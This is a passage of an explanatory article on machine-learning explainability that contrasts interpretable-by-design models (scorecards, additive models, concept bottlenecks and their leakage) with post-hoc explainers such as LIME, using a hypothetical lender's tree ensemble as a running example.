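# Ante-hoc and post-hoc explainability in machine learning, and the place of global mimic models

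## Black boxes, interpretable models and what an explanation is measured against

Explainability in machine learning is the degree to which people can understand why a model gives its outputs. Researchers usually divide the methods for achieving it into two kinds. With an ante-hoc method, a developer makes the model explainable before or during training, typically by choosing a form simple enough to read, such as a short decision tree. A post-hoc method explains a model that someone has already trained, usually one that nobody can read. A global mimic falls between the two. It is a readable model that a developer trains on an unreadable model's outputs to reproduce that model's behaviour over the whole range of inputs. Authors disagree about whether it is post-hoc, ante-hoc or a third kind.

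*A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning* (Burkart and Huber, 2020) lists banking among the fields that demand explanations, because a bank is legally obliged to be able to say why it refused a customer credit. Credit scores can also be arbitrary. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) cites a study of 500,000 records in which 29% of consumers had scores that differed by at least fifty points across three American credit bureaus. Such a gap can cost a borrower tens of thousands of dollars over the life of a mortgage.

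### A lender with 500 trees

A hypothetical lender knows four things about each applicant: income, debt, years at the current address and postcode. Its model is an ensemble of 500 decision trees. Each tree is a flow chart of questions, such as "is income above 30,000?", that ends in a verdict, and the majority verdict decides the application. The lender tests the ensemble on 1,000 past borrowers whose records it kept out of training. It knows which of them repaid, and the ensemble's output matches the outcome for 900 of them, an accuracy of 90%.

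The lender got its ensemble by supervised learning, which means learning from examples with known answers. Write $\mathbf{x}_i$ for the four facts about past applicant $i$ and $y_i$ for the true label, here whether the applicant repaid. A model $h$ is any rule that turns an $\mathbf{x}$ into a predicted $y$. An error measure $S$ compares prediction and label; in the simplest version it is 0 when they agree and 1 when they differ. Training then means searching a set $\mathcal{H}$ of candidate models for the one with the lowest average error on $n$ labelled examples:

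$$h^* = \underset{h \in \mathcal{H}}{\operatorname{argmin}} \; \frac{S(h(\mathbf{x}_1), y_1) + S(h(\mathbf{x}_2), y_2) + \dots + S(h(\mathbf{x}_n), y_n)}{n}$$

Burkart and Huber write $b$ for a black box and $w$ for an interpretable model (the letter stands for "white box"). Both take the same inputs and return the same kind of output, but they come from different sets of candidate models. For example, $b$ might come from the set of neural networks with one hidden layer and $w$ from the set of decision trees of depth three.

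The formula for average error does not measure how readable a model is. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) suggests that people ask for interpretability when they care about something the average error leaves out, such as whether a hiring model's choices are legal as well as productive, or whether a model will stay accurate after its own use changes the conditions it learned from.

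### Secret boxes and complicated boxes

"Black box" has two meanings, and many loose arguments confuse the two. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) defines a black box as either a function too complicated for any human to comprehend or a function that is proprietary. Deep neural networks tend to be black boxes because of their complexity. American courts use COMPAS, a commercial score that predicts whether someone will be arrested again, in parole and bail decisions. COMPAS is a black box because its owner keeps the formula secret.

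Frank Rosenblatt, a pioneer of neural networks, used the term "black box" as early as 1957, though for a single neuron. The term sounds odd for a complicated model that anyone may inspect. Héder, a researcher at the institute SZTAKI, points out that a computer stores every bit of a learned model in a form that people can easily examine, and wonders why anyone would call it a black box. The reason must be that people can examine a model without understanding it. *An Interpretable Probabilistic Approach for Demystifying Black-box Predictive Models* (2020) defines a black box as having internals that are either unknown to the observer, or known but impossible for humans to understand.

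A model can be a black box to different observers for different reasons. A refused applicant cannot see any of the lender's 500 trees because the lender keeps them secret. The lender's own analysts can read every threshold in every tree, but the ensemble is too complicated for them to say in a sentence or two what it does as a whole. Publishing a model removes only the secrecy. That would be enough for a company that keeps a five-line scorecard in a safe, but if the lender published its 500 trees, the applicant would still face the same difficulty as the analysts.

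### What it takes to read a model

A model is interpretable if its intended readers can follow the model's own structure. Lipton distinguishes three things that "follow" could mean.

- **Simulatability** applies to the entire model. A person can take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation to the output in a reasonable time.
- **Decomposability** applies to the parts. Each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning, as when a node in a medical decision tree picks out the patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150.
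- **Algorithmic transparency** applies to the training procedure. For a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, mathematicians can prove that training arrives at a single solution. Nobody can offer a comparable guarantee for modern deep learning.

The lender's ensemble shows that a model can have one of these properties without another. Each question in each tree is easy to understand, so the ensemble does well on decomposability, at least piece by piece. But if every tree is ten questions deep, working out the verdict for a single applicant takes up to 5,000 comparisons and then a count of votes, which is too much for a person to simulate by hand.

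A model's size matters more to its interpretability than its type. Lipton argues that linear models, rule lists and decision trees are not inherently interpretable, since a deep enough tree or a long enough list can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. He also warns against reading too much into parts of a model that look meaningful. For example, in a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the other inputs include old age, infancy and immune deficiency.

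Later authors have kept Lipton's three terms but changed what they cover. Arrieta and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, hold that a simulatable model is automatically decomposable and algorithmically transparent, which doesn't follow from Lipton's definitions. A two-line rule about "feature 17" and "feature 42" is easy to simulate, but it isn't decomposable, because its inputs mean nothing to the person simulating it. The nesting makes more sense if algorithmic transparency refers to the calculation that a finished model performs. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) uses the term this way, to mean that the mathematical process from input to output is fully open to scrutiny. This is a different property from knowing that training will converge, so readers need to check which one an author means by "algorithmic transparency".

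What counts as interpretable also depends on the reader. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, note that machine-learning practitioners may be able to read a small Bayesian network (a graph of variables joined by conditional probabilities), while laypeople would be more comfortable with a few weighted features. Rudin goes further, saying that interpretability is specific to a domain and so can have no all-purpose definition. As a working description, she calls a model interpretable if its developer has constrained its form to make it useful to someone or consistent with what people know about the domain. For example, a lender could require that a higher income never lowers an applicant's chances of approval.

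### The whole model or a single decision

A global explanation covers the model's overall behaviour, such as "the ensemble refuses most applicants whose debt exceeds half their income." A local explanation covers one output, such as "the ensemble refused this application because of the debt, and would have approved it if the debt had been 4,000 lower." Guidotti and colleagues distinguish the two by whether a person can follow all the reasoning that leads to all the possible outcomes or only the reasons for a specific decision.

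A local explanation can be right about one case and misleading about others. For example, years at an address might decide the outcome for one borderline applicant and hardly matter for anyone else. Ribeiro et al. point out that an explanation that matches the model everywhere also matches it near any given input, but a match near one input doesn't guarantee a match elsewhere. They add that finding explanations of a complex model that are both readable and globally right remains a challenge.

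Methods also vary in how much access to the model they need. A model-agnostic method works on any model because it only submits inputs and reads outputs. A model-specific method works on one class of model, and *Current methods in explainable artificial intelligence and future prospects for integrative physiology* (Finzel, 2025) describes such methods as using the model's internal parameters or representations. Counting how often the lender's trees split on postcode is model-specific, while resubmitting the same application with a new postcode to see whether the verdict changes is model-agnostic. An outsider who cannot see inside the model can use only model-agnostic methods, and only if the owner permits queries.

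"Post-hoc" and "model-agnostic" have different meanings. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of methods for language-processing networks, notes that many post-hoc methods are model-agnostic but some apply only to certain kinds of model. It also notes that people can often apply post-hoc methods to models that are already interpretable.

### Accuracy, fidelity and faithfulness

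Accuracy compares a model with the world. Fidelity compares a mimic with the black box it copies. Guidotti and colleagues measure both with the same statistics, except that for fidelity the black box's output takes the place of the true label. Over $n$ test cases, with $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equal to 1 when the statement in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise:

$$\text{accuracy}(b) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[b(\mathbf{x}_i) = y_i] \qquad \text{fidelity}(w, b) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[w(\mathbf{x}_i) = b(\mathbf{x}_i)]$$

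When the output is a number, such as a probability of repayment, researchers use a measure of distance instead of a count of matches. *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024) lists two such measures, mean squared error and the share of variance left unexplained.

The formula for fidelity does not include the label $y_i$. A mimic that matches the lender's ensemble on all 1,000 test applicants has a fidelity of 100%, and it repeats the ensemble's 100 mistakes along with its 900 correct predictions. If the ensemble were right only half the time, a perfect mimic would be too, and its fidelity would still be 100%. The choice of measure therefore has to depend on what the mimic is for. *A Unified Approach* notes that researchers judge extracted rules by fidelity when the rules are meant to explain a black box's predictions, and mainly by accuracy on new data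 when they are meant to serve as a more understandable predictor.

Faithfulness is how well an explanation reflects the way the model reaches its output. A mimic can have high fidelity without being faithful. Rudin gives the example of a black box that predicts re-arrest from age and criminal history and does not explicitly use race. Age and criminal history correlate with race in the data she has worked with, so a mimic with a rule about race could reproduce the predictions fairly well. It would have high fidelity but would wrongly imply that the black box explicitly uses race.

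Rudin thinks something like this happened when the news organisation ProPublica investigated COMPAS. ProPublica fitted a linear model that included race to the COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not depend on race beyond its correlation with age and criminal history. Her objection is sound, but it doesn't apply to ProPublica's other finding. Guidotti and colleagues report that ProPublica also found that, among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS put black defendants in the high-risk group twice as often as white defendants. This finding compares scores with outcomes, so it doesn't depend on how COMPAS works internally.

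Faithfulness concerns a model's internal workings, so researchers have to measure it indirectly. One approach, which *A Unified Approach* calls "internal fidelity", compares the mimic's ranking of the most important inputs with the black box's own ranking. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) describes another, in which a tester removes the attributes that the explanation marks as important, one after another, and checks whether the black box's performance falls, as it should if the explanation was right. But a loan application with the income missing resembles nothing in the training data, so the ensemble's response to it may reveal little about how it treats ordinary applications. Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Human-annotated rationales and explainable text classification*, raise the same worry about deleting words from a text. They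 also cite the view that complete faithfulness may be impossible and that researchers should grade it on a scale.

Herrewijnen and colleagues separate faithfulness from plausibility, which is whether people find an explanation convincing. The two are easy to confuse because a convincing explanation feels true. Lipton describes a system in which one model chooses moves in a game and another, trained on human players' explanations, puts the strategy into words. The second model's explanations may sound like those of a thoughtful player and still misdescribe how the first model chose its moves.

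### Where the Latin labels come from

The term "post-hoc" was in use before "ante-hoc". Lipton contrasts post-hoc explanations with "transparency" and does not use "ante-hoc". Holzinger, Biemann and colleagues (2017) use both terms in *What do we need to build explainable AI systems*, a paper on medical AI that is an early source for the pair, though perhaps not the first. They take the terms from legal Latin, citing a 2009 work by Fellmeth and Horwitz, and define "ante-hoc" as "before this" and "post-hoc" as "after this", where "this" is "the event in question". Holzinger, Langs and colleagues (2019) repeat the passage almost word for word in *Causability and explainability of artificial intelligence in medicine*. By 2025, "ante-hoc" was established enough for *ACM Computing Surveys* to publish *Ante-Hoc Methods for Interpretable Deep Models* by Di Marino, Bevilacqua and colleagues (2025).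 "Intrinsic" is also commonly used instead of "ante-hoc".

The distinction between ante-hoc and post-hoc explainability can be made without the Latin terms. A survey article co-written by the Wisconsin computer scientist Shavlik divides the ways of getting comprehensible models from neural networks into extracting rules from a trained network and learning a simple network directly.

The terms "ante-hoc" and "post-hoc" are ambiguous because the event they refer to could be almost anything. Burkart and Huber take it to be the creation of the model, so ante-hoc interpretability is there from the start and post-hoc interpretability comes afterwards. Herrewijnen and colleagues take it to be a single prediction. Their ante-hoc explainer first picks out the relevant sentences of a text and passes only those to the classifier, and they add "intra-hoc" for explanations that arise while the model makes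 its prediction. A small decision tree is therefore ante-hoc in the first survey and intra-hoc in the second. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) generalises the timing definition by calling an explanation at time $t_E$ ante-hoc whenever $t_E < t_X$, where $t_X$ is the time of whatever needs explaining. Only a definition based on when the model is trained captures the choice between building a readable model and explaining an unreadable one.

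Sokol and Vogt (2023), in *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*, call the term "ante-hoc" overloaded, since some authors use it for models that are transparent to people in general and others for models that have a constrained form and take technical knowledge to read. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) objects to calling every ante-hoc model inherently interpretable. Some neural networks are explainable only because their designers intervened to make them so, for instance by having the network learn, alongside its classification, the features that are meant to explain it. The survey counts these networks as ante-hoc but reserves "inherently interpretable" for models that need no such intervention.

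## Models that are interpretable by construction

A developer who wants a readable model can rule out every other kind before training starts. The lender found its ensemble by searching a set $\mathcal{H}$ of candidate models for the one with the lowest average error. Burkart and Huber define ante-hoc learning as the same search over a smaller set, $\mathcal{I}$, that contains only interpretable models:

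$$w^* = \underset{w \in \mathcal{I}}{\operatorname{argmin}} \; \frac{S(w(\mathbf{x}_1), y_1) + S(w(\mathbf{x}_2), y_2) + \dots + S(w(\mathbf{x}_n), y_n)}{n}$$

The examples, the labels and the error measure stay the same. The formula contains no black box, and the selected model $w^*$ is the one deployed. Since every model in $\mathcal{I}$ also belongs to $\mathcal{H}$, the best interpretable model can match but not beat the best model overall on the training examples, though whether it does worse on new applicants is disputed.

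The formula leaves the choice of models in $\mathcal{I}$ to the developer. The simplest restriction is a size limit. A binary decision tree of depth three contains at most seven questions and eight leaves, the end points that give the predictions, so it fits on a card.

Sparsity limits how many inputs can affect the output. A developer can impose it by having the training program minimise

$$\text{average error} + C \times \text{number of inputs used}$$

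With $C = 0.01$, the program uses postcode only if this raises accuracy on the training examples by more than one percentage point. Burkart and Huber say sparsity is needed because people's cognitive capacity is limited. They also cite a warning that a very simple model can misrepresent how the inputs relate to the outcome.

A monotonicity constraint makes a model easier to understand without making it smaller. Suppose the lender requires that a higher income never hurts an applicant. If this is a hard constraint, it removes every model that violates it from $\mathcal{I}$, so a reader knows the direction of income's effect for all applicants without checking any of them. If it is a soft constraint, it only penalizes violations, so the reader has to allow for exceptions.

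### Scorecards and additive curves

A scoring system is a linear model that people can work out on paper. It gives points for each fact about a case, adds them up and compares the total with a threshold. The lender's might look like this, with approval for any total of zero or more:

| Fact about the applicant | Points |
|---|---|
| Income above 30,000 | +3 |
| Debt above half of income | −4 |
| Two years or more at current address | +1 |

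An applicant with an income of 28,000, a debt of 16,000 and one year at her address scores −4, and the lender refuses her. With a debt of 12,000 she would score 0 and get the loan. Postcode earns no points, so it cannot affect any applicant's score.

To train this scorecard, a developer could let each of the three facts score any whole number from −5 to 5. That gives 11 × 11 × 11 = 1,331 possible sets of points, and a computer can try them all. With thirty candidate facts there are more than $10^{31}$ sets, which is too many to try, so the developer needs a more efficient search method. Fitting an ordinary linear model and rounding its weights is quicker, but the rounded scorecard may not be the best one.

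Scorecards have cliffs. An applicant who earns 30,001 gets three points more than one who earns 29,999. A generalised additive model replaces the points with a curve for each input. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, the 2025 survey, writes its output as a sum, which for the lender's four inputs is:

$$F(\mathbf{x}) = \beta_0 + f_{\text{income}}(x_{\text{income}}) + f_{\text{debt}}(x_{\text{debt}}) + f_{\text{years}}(x_{\text{years}}) + f_{\text{postcode}}(x_{\text{postcode}})$$

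Here $\beta_0$ is a baseline, and each $f$ is a function of one input that can bend in whatever way the data suggest.

The explainable boosting machine, developed by researchers at Microsoft, is a widely used way to learn the curves. Every curve starts flat at zero. For each past borrower, the training program calculates the gap between the actual outcome and the current prediction. It fits a very small decision tree to those gaps using income alone, and adds a small fraction of the tree's output to the income curve. Then it recalculates the gaps and does the same with debt alone, then years at the address, then postcode. It repeats this cycle thousands of times.

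This produces more trees than the lender's ensemble has, but each tree uses only one input. The program can therefore add up all the income trees into a single income curve, do the same for the other inputs, and discard the trees. A reader of the boosting machine sees four graphs, one for each input. The lender's ensemble can't be reduced this way because its trees mix inputs.

Suppose $F$ is the logarithm of the odds that an applicant repays, so that zero means even odds. For the same applicant, the lender reads one value off each curve:

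| Term | Applicant's value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | | +1.2 |
| Income | 28,000 | −0.3 |
| Debt | 16,000 | −0.9 |
| Years at address | 1 | −0.2 |
| Postcode | hers | +0.1 |

The sum is −0.1, which gives a repayment probability of $1/(1+e^{0.1})$, or 47.5%. If the lender approves only applicants above 50%, it refuses her, mostly because of her debt. If the debt curve is at −0.4 for a debt of 12,000, that smaller debt would raise the sum to +0.4 and the probability to about 60%.

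A pure sum can't express a rule such as "debt matters only when income is low". The explainable boosting machine can add a few functions of two inputs at once, displayed as heat maps, but each one gives the reader more to study. Correlated inputs are a separate problem. The 2025 survey points out that when one input of a linear model depends on another, the weights no longer show how much each contributes. Curves have the same problem. If people who stay longer at one address also tend to earn more, training can attribute the effect to either income or years at the address. The curves still show exactly what the model adds for each input, but they are a poor guide to why people repay.

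### Concept bottlenecks and prototypes

Scorecards and additive curves are interpretable only if their inputs are meaningful. An x-ray consists of pixels, and no single pixel is a reason for a diagnosis. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) therefore splits the prediction into two steps. A network $g$ turns the image into scores for named concepts, such as "bone spurs" or "narrow joint space", and a second model $f$ predicts the severity of arthritis from those scores alone. The whole model is $f(g(\mathbf{x}))$. Training requires examples with both concept labels and final labels.

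There are three ways to train the two parts. In independent training, $f$ learns from the true concept labels and $g$ separately learns to predict them. In sequential training, $g$ learns first and $f$ then learns from $g$'s scores. In joint training, both learn together by minimising the error on the final label plus $\lambda$ times the error on the concepts. A small $\lambda$ penalises concept errors only lightly, so training can make $g$'s concept predictions less accurate if that improves the final prediction.

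Koh and colleagues tested the design with ten concepts on 36,369 knee x-rays graded from 0 to 3, and with 112 concepts, such as wing colour, on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. On the x-rays, the joint model's typical error (root mean square error) was 0.418 of a grade, compared with 0.441 for an ordinary network. On the birds, it named the wrong species 19.9% of the time, compared with 17.5% for the ordinary network.

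The bottleneck also lets people correct the model. A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is an artefact can overwrite the bone-spur score, and $f$ then recalculates the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by substituting the true concept values. Correcting two of the ten concepts cut the typical error on the x-rays from more than 0.4 to about 0.3. They say it would take careful human studies to show that a radiologist and a model do better together than either alone.

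The only part of this model a person can read is the list of concept scores in the middle. The network $g$ is as opaque as any other deep network, and for the x-rays $f$ was a small neural network as well. The list helps only if each score measures the concept it is named after.

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, mention prototype networks as another class that offers a degree of interpretability. These networks explain how they classify an image by pointing to its resemblance to examples. The best-known version, ProtoPNet, converts each patch of a photograph into a list of numbers. It compares these lists with a stock of learned prototypes, perhaps ten per species if the task is to identify birds, and records how close the best-matching patch comes to each prototype. A weighted sum of these similarities gives a score for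 each species. During training, each prototype is periodically replaced with the nearest patch from a real training photograph, so that a person can see it. The explanation has the form "this wing resembles that wing, which belongs to a cardinal".

### Models with the right form that people cannot read

Membership in $\mathcal{I}$ depends on a model's form, but a model can have an approved form and still be impossible to follow. Sokol and Vogt describe an overwhelmingly large decision tree as transparent but no longer interpretable. If a lender's tree has 4,096 leaves and is balanced, each applicant passes through only twelve questions, since $2^{12} = 4{,}096$. An analyst can check a single refusal in a minute but cannot summarise the lending policy. Sokol and Vogt note that an algorithm can restore some understanding by extracting short rules from the tree, or by comparing two neighbouring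 leaves to find a small change that would reverse a decision. The large tree therefore belongs in $\mathcal{I}$ if the lender only has to justify single decisions, but not if a regulator wants to review the policy.

A sparse linear model can be hard to interpret because of its inputs, and making the model smaller won't fix that. Suppose a neural network first converts each applicant's bank statements into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers with no individual meaning, and a linear model then uses three of them. The formula might be $0.8 z_{12} - 1.1 z_{87} + 0.3 z_{212}$. Anyone could work it out by hand, but the answer would explain nothing, because nobody knows what $z_{87}$ is. Sokol and Vogt give a sparse model on embeddings as a case where reasoning of any kind hardly helps. The restriction to $\mathcal{I}$ therefore has to cover the inputs as well as the model.

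Prototype networks have the same weakness, and their pictures make it harder to notice. The model measures similarity between lists of numbers, and the training procedure I have described does not require two patches with similar numbers to look alike to people.

 

If most training photographs of one species were taken over water, a patch of wing may match a prototype because of the glare around it. The reader sees two wings and assumes the wings caused the match. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) found signs of a similar mismatch in concept bottlenecks. Their saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a score, showed that the score for wing pattern depended on the entire bird and that the score for leg colour did not depend on the leg. They caution that saliency maps may not suit this kind of model.

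### Concept leakage

Experiments on concept leakage give firmer evidence that concept scores can fail to match their names. A concept score leaks when it carries information beyond the concept it is named after. For example, the lender might train a bottleneck on bank statements, with "regular salary" as one of its concepts. Two applicants both have regular salaries, but one scores 0.91 and the other 0.93. If the difference tracks their postcodes, $f$ can use postcode even though it is not a listed concept.

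Margeloiu and colleagues tested for this by shrinking the bottleneck to one concept. Using the knee x-rays, they compared each model with an "oracle" that predicts the grade from that concept's true value. For one of the ten concepts, the oracle's typical error was 0.80 of a grade and the independently trained model's was 0.79. The jointly trained model's was 0.44, almost as good as the 0.42 it achieved with all ten concepts. A score that measured only that concept could not have produced so small an error, so the jointly trained model's score must also have carried much of the information the other nine would have contributed.

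Joint training rewards $g$ for passing extra information through the concept scores, and training $g$ first isn't enough to prevent this, as Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. Their task was to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones, using only two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five". They removed all fours and fives from the data, so both concepts were false for every image and a model that used their true values could only guess. The sequentially trained bottleneck was still right 69% of the time, because its scores are probabilities that vary with how much an image looks like a four or a five, and so carry a good deal of information about which digit it is.

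A missing concept makes leakage worse. In another experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues, three independent quantities were each positive or negative, and the label recorded whether at least two were positive. When two of the signs disagree, the label depends on the third, so a model given only those two can only guess. A network given the two true signs reached 0.875 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking of cases. A jointly trained bottleneck with the same two concepts reached 0.999, and each of its two concept scores also predicted the missing third sign, at about 0.75 on the same scale. The researchers tried adding an unnamed slot to the model for the missing information, but the slot did not reliably capture it. Forcing the concept scores to be uncorrelated didn't stop the leakage either, since uncorrelated quantities can still carry information about each other.

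Leakage undermines both purposes of a bottleneck, which are to let people interpret the model and correct its concepts. People who read the weights in $f$ may credit a concept with importance that belongs to the extra information it carries, and people who correct a concept may erase information that $f$ was using. Koh and colleagues had already found that putting in the true concept values slightly increased the error of a joint model trained on the x-rays with a small $\lambda$.

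Leakage is hard to spot because it doesn't lower accuracy on the final task. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) illustrates this with a model that predicts "male" correctly by hiding the name of a basketball team in the concept "young". *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage as the accuracy a model achieves above the best that anyone could achieve from the true concepts. By that measure the digit model leaks 19 percentage points. Parisini and colleagues use mutual information, written $I(A;B)$, which is how much knowing $A$ reduces uncertainty about $B$. A concept leaks about the task when its predicted score $\hat{C}$ says more about the label $Y$ than its true value $C$ does:

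$$I(\hat{C}; Y) > I(C; Y)$$

They define a second score that measures how much concepts reveal about one another, and report that the two scores together strongly predict how models respond to corrections.

A low leakage score does not prove that a bottleneck works, however. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs, using one training run each. The plain bottleneck scored 0.052 for leakage about the task, and two designs with richer concept representations scored 0.098 and 0.108. An energy-based design scored only 0.002, but that was because it predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts, so its concept scores had little to do with the decision.

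The most direct fix for leakage is to round each concept score to yes or no before passing it to $f$. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this on artificial data in which the concepts are unrelated to the label. The model was highly accurate with unrounded scores, which could only be due to leakage, and rounding reduced its accuracy to about 50%, as expected. Because rounding discards the model's uncertainty, the same paper runs the concept predictor many times with random parts switched off, rounds each result and averages them. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* instead restricts which concepts can influence which predictions, and reports less leakage.

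Researchers disagree on whether rounding eliminates leakage. Parisini and colleagues hold that a bottleneck with yes-or-no concepts and independent training cannot leak, by definition. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of random, meaningless yes-or-no concepts captured more about the data than one might expect. The disagreement is partly about what counts as leakage. Many yes-or-no answers can jointly identify an image even if each is perfectly accurate, which Parisini and colleagues would not count as leakage. But rounded scores can also contain informative errors. If the digit model marks some nines as fours, those errors indicate to $f$ that the digit is odd.

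Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues against trying to remove all leakage. Concept lists are nearly always incomplete, he says, and a strict bottleneck can't recognise reptiles if nobody thought to include "scales". He calls leakage benign when the model stays accurate and still improves as people correct its concepts, and he proposes training models to predict well when all their concepts have been corrected. This is a reasonable answer to the complaint that leakage spoils corrections, but a weaker one to the complaint that it hides the reasons for a prediction. Parisini and colleagues give the example of a cancer model whose concepts describe only a local biopsy, so it encodes signs of metastasis in the score for tumour grade. Even if the model responds well to corrections, a doctor who reads "high grade" still won't know that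 the recommendation is based on metastasis.

### The reader that "ante-hoc" presupposes

In all these cases a person could inspect every number and still misunderstand the model. Sokol and Vogt conclude that transparency is necessary for understanding but doesn't produce it. They express the point as a formula:

$$\text{Explainability} = \text{Reasoning}(\text{Transparency} \mid \text{Context})$$

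A person or an algorithm has to reason about what an interpretable model reveals, and how well they do this depends on the setting and on what the person already knows.

They find that authors call a model ante-hoc for different reasons: it is self-explanatory, its explanation and prediction come from the same source, or its form obeys the constraints of its field. None of these definitions specifies who should be able to understand the model. The definition based on constraints, which they take from Rudin, requires the inputs, parameters and training algorithm to make sense, but doesn't require anyone to be able to work through the model by hand. An engineer could approve a lending model under this definition even though a refused applicant might learn nothing from it.

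Sokol and Vogt therefore replace the single label with a set of questions. Some are about the model, such as whether its parts are comprehensible and whether it handles information in sequence, as a tree does, or all at once, as a neural network does. Others are about whether a person can take in the explanation piece by piece, whether it comes from the model itself or from a separate one, and who does the reasoning. By these criteria, a rule that an algorithm extracts from a large tree after training has more in common with reading the tree than with a guess based on another model. That is right about faithfulness, but it doesn't overturn the definition based on training time, because the extracted rule can be both post-hoc and entirely faithful.

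The 2025 survey classes concept bottlenecks as ante-hoc but not inherently interpretable, and linear models and decision trees as inherently interpretable because they need no extra effort. The distinction is useful, but effort is a poor test for it. A scorecard's whole-number points and a boosting machine's one-input trees take a lot of design work, and their only purpose is to make those models readable. A better test is whether the terms a model uses have a meaning that doesn't depend on its training. "Debt above half of income" means the same thing whatever the model does with it, but "bone spur" in a concept bottleneck is the name of a number that the model was trained to match to the presence of bone spurs. That number may match them imperfectly or reflect something else as well.

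### What people infer from transparent models

Even when a model's meaning is clear, readers may infer more from it than it supports. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024) tested this with 200 people in Britain, 79% of whom had little or no knowledge of machine learning. The researchers trained two transparent models on a diabetes dataset, a logistic regression (a linear model that outputs a probability) and a decision tree, and assigned each participant to one of them. Because the models were transparent, every explanation was accurate, so any misunderstanding had to come from the reader.

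Each participant saw four explanations in random order. One showed the model itself, as an equation or a tree. Another ranked the inputs by overall importance. A third plotted how the prediction for one person changes with two of the inputs, and a fourth described a small change that would reverse the prediction. After each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. They could judge one from the explanation. The other was relevant but went beyond the explanation, so the right answer was "cannot infer". For example, the plot of two inputs doesn't show whether they are the most influential of the seven.

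For statements that the explanation did settle, participants answered correctly 85% of the time with the plot, 68% with the importance ranking, 53% with the reversing change and 50% with the model itself. Guessing "true" or "false" at random would also give 50%, so full access to a readable model gave these participants no measurable help with the question they were asked.

They did much worse at recognising what they could not conclude from an explanation. The best result was 39%, for the reversing change, and they did significantly worse with the plot and the importance ranking, although these were the easiest to understand. Participants who wrongly drew a conclusion from the importance ranking or from the model itself were also more confident than those who correctly declined to. Participants drew unwarranted conclusions more often from the decision tree than from the logistic regression,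 perhaps because a tree looks simpler. For instance, they tended to assume that the question at the top of the tree was the most important one, which is not always true.

The format of the test may exaggerate the problem. "Cannot infer" was the right answer to four of the eight statements, but participants chose it less than twice on average, perhaps because people taking a quiz expect every question to have a definite answer. The statements also differed between explanations, so some of the gaps in scores could reflect harder questions, although the researchers used pilot studies to even out the difficulty. Neither point explains the 50% score on the models themselves, where participants had the answer in front of them.

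## Explanations extracted from a trained model

A refused applicant asks the lender why, and the lender has only its 500 trees to answer from. Unless it replaces the ensemble, the answer has to come from examining it after training. Burkart and Huber define the tool for this job, an explainer, as a function:

$$e : (\mathcal{X} \to \mathcal{Y}) \times (\mathcal{X} \times \mathcal{Y}) \to \mathcal{E}$$

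Here $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of possible inputs, $\mathcal{Y}$ the set of possible outputs and $\mathcal{E}$ the set of possible explanations. The function's first argument is a model, which maps inputs to outputs, and its second is data. It returns an explanation, which might be a sentence, a list of weights or a graph. A global explainer, written $e(b, \mathcal{D}')$, takes the model and a dataset. A local explainer, written $e(b, (\mathbf{x}, y))$, takes the model and a single case with its prediction.

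An explainer makes no predictions of its own, so the ensemble $b$ still decides every application. The definition also allows an interpretable model in place of $b$. For example, tracing one applicant's path through a small decision tree is a local explanation, and listing the weights of a linear model is a global one that needs no data.

*A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning* (Hall, Cox and colleagues, 2021) explains that American lenders who refuse credit must give the applicant the principal reasons in writing. The notice must accurately describe the inputs the lender considered, but it need not say how or why they counted against the applicant. Regulators' commentary suggests that more than four reasons may not be meaningful to a consumer. Hall and colleagues expect local explanations to be a main source of these reasons when the lender uses a machine learning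 model.

### Fitting a line near one applicant

One of the best-known local explainers is LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", which *Why Should I Trust You?* introduced. It fits a small linear model to the black box in the neighbourhood of one case. For the applicant with an income of 28,000 and a debt of 16,000, the program would do the following:

1. Make several thousand copies of her application and change the facts in each at random.
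2. Submit every copy to the ensemble and record its score, such as the share of trees that vote to approve.
3. Give each copy $\mathbf{z}$ a weight that shrinks with its distance $D$ from the real application $\mathbf{x}$.
4. Fit a linear model $g$ to the weighted scores, using no more than a set number of inputs, and report its coefficients.

The weight in the third step is $\pi_{\mathbf{x}}(\mathbf{z}) = \exp(-D(\mathbf{x}, \mathbf{z})^2/\sigma^2)$. The user picks $\sigma$, which sets the size of the neighbourhood. A copy at distance $\sigma$ counts for 37% as much as the original, and one at twice that distance for less than 2%. The fitting step then minimises

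$$\sum_{\mathbf{z}} \pi_{\mathbf{x}}(\mathbf{z})\,\bigl(b(\mathbf{z}) - g(\mathbf{z})\bigr)^2$$

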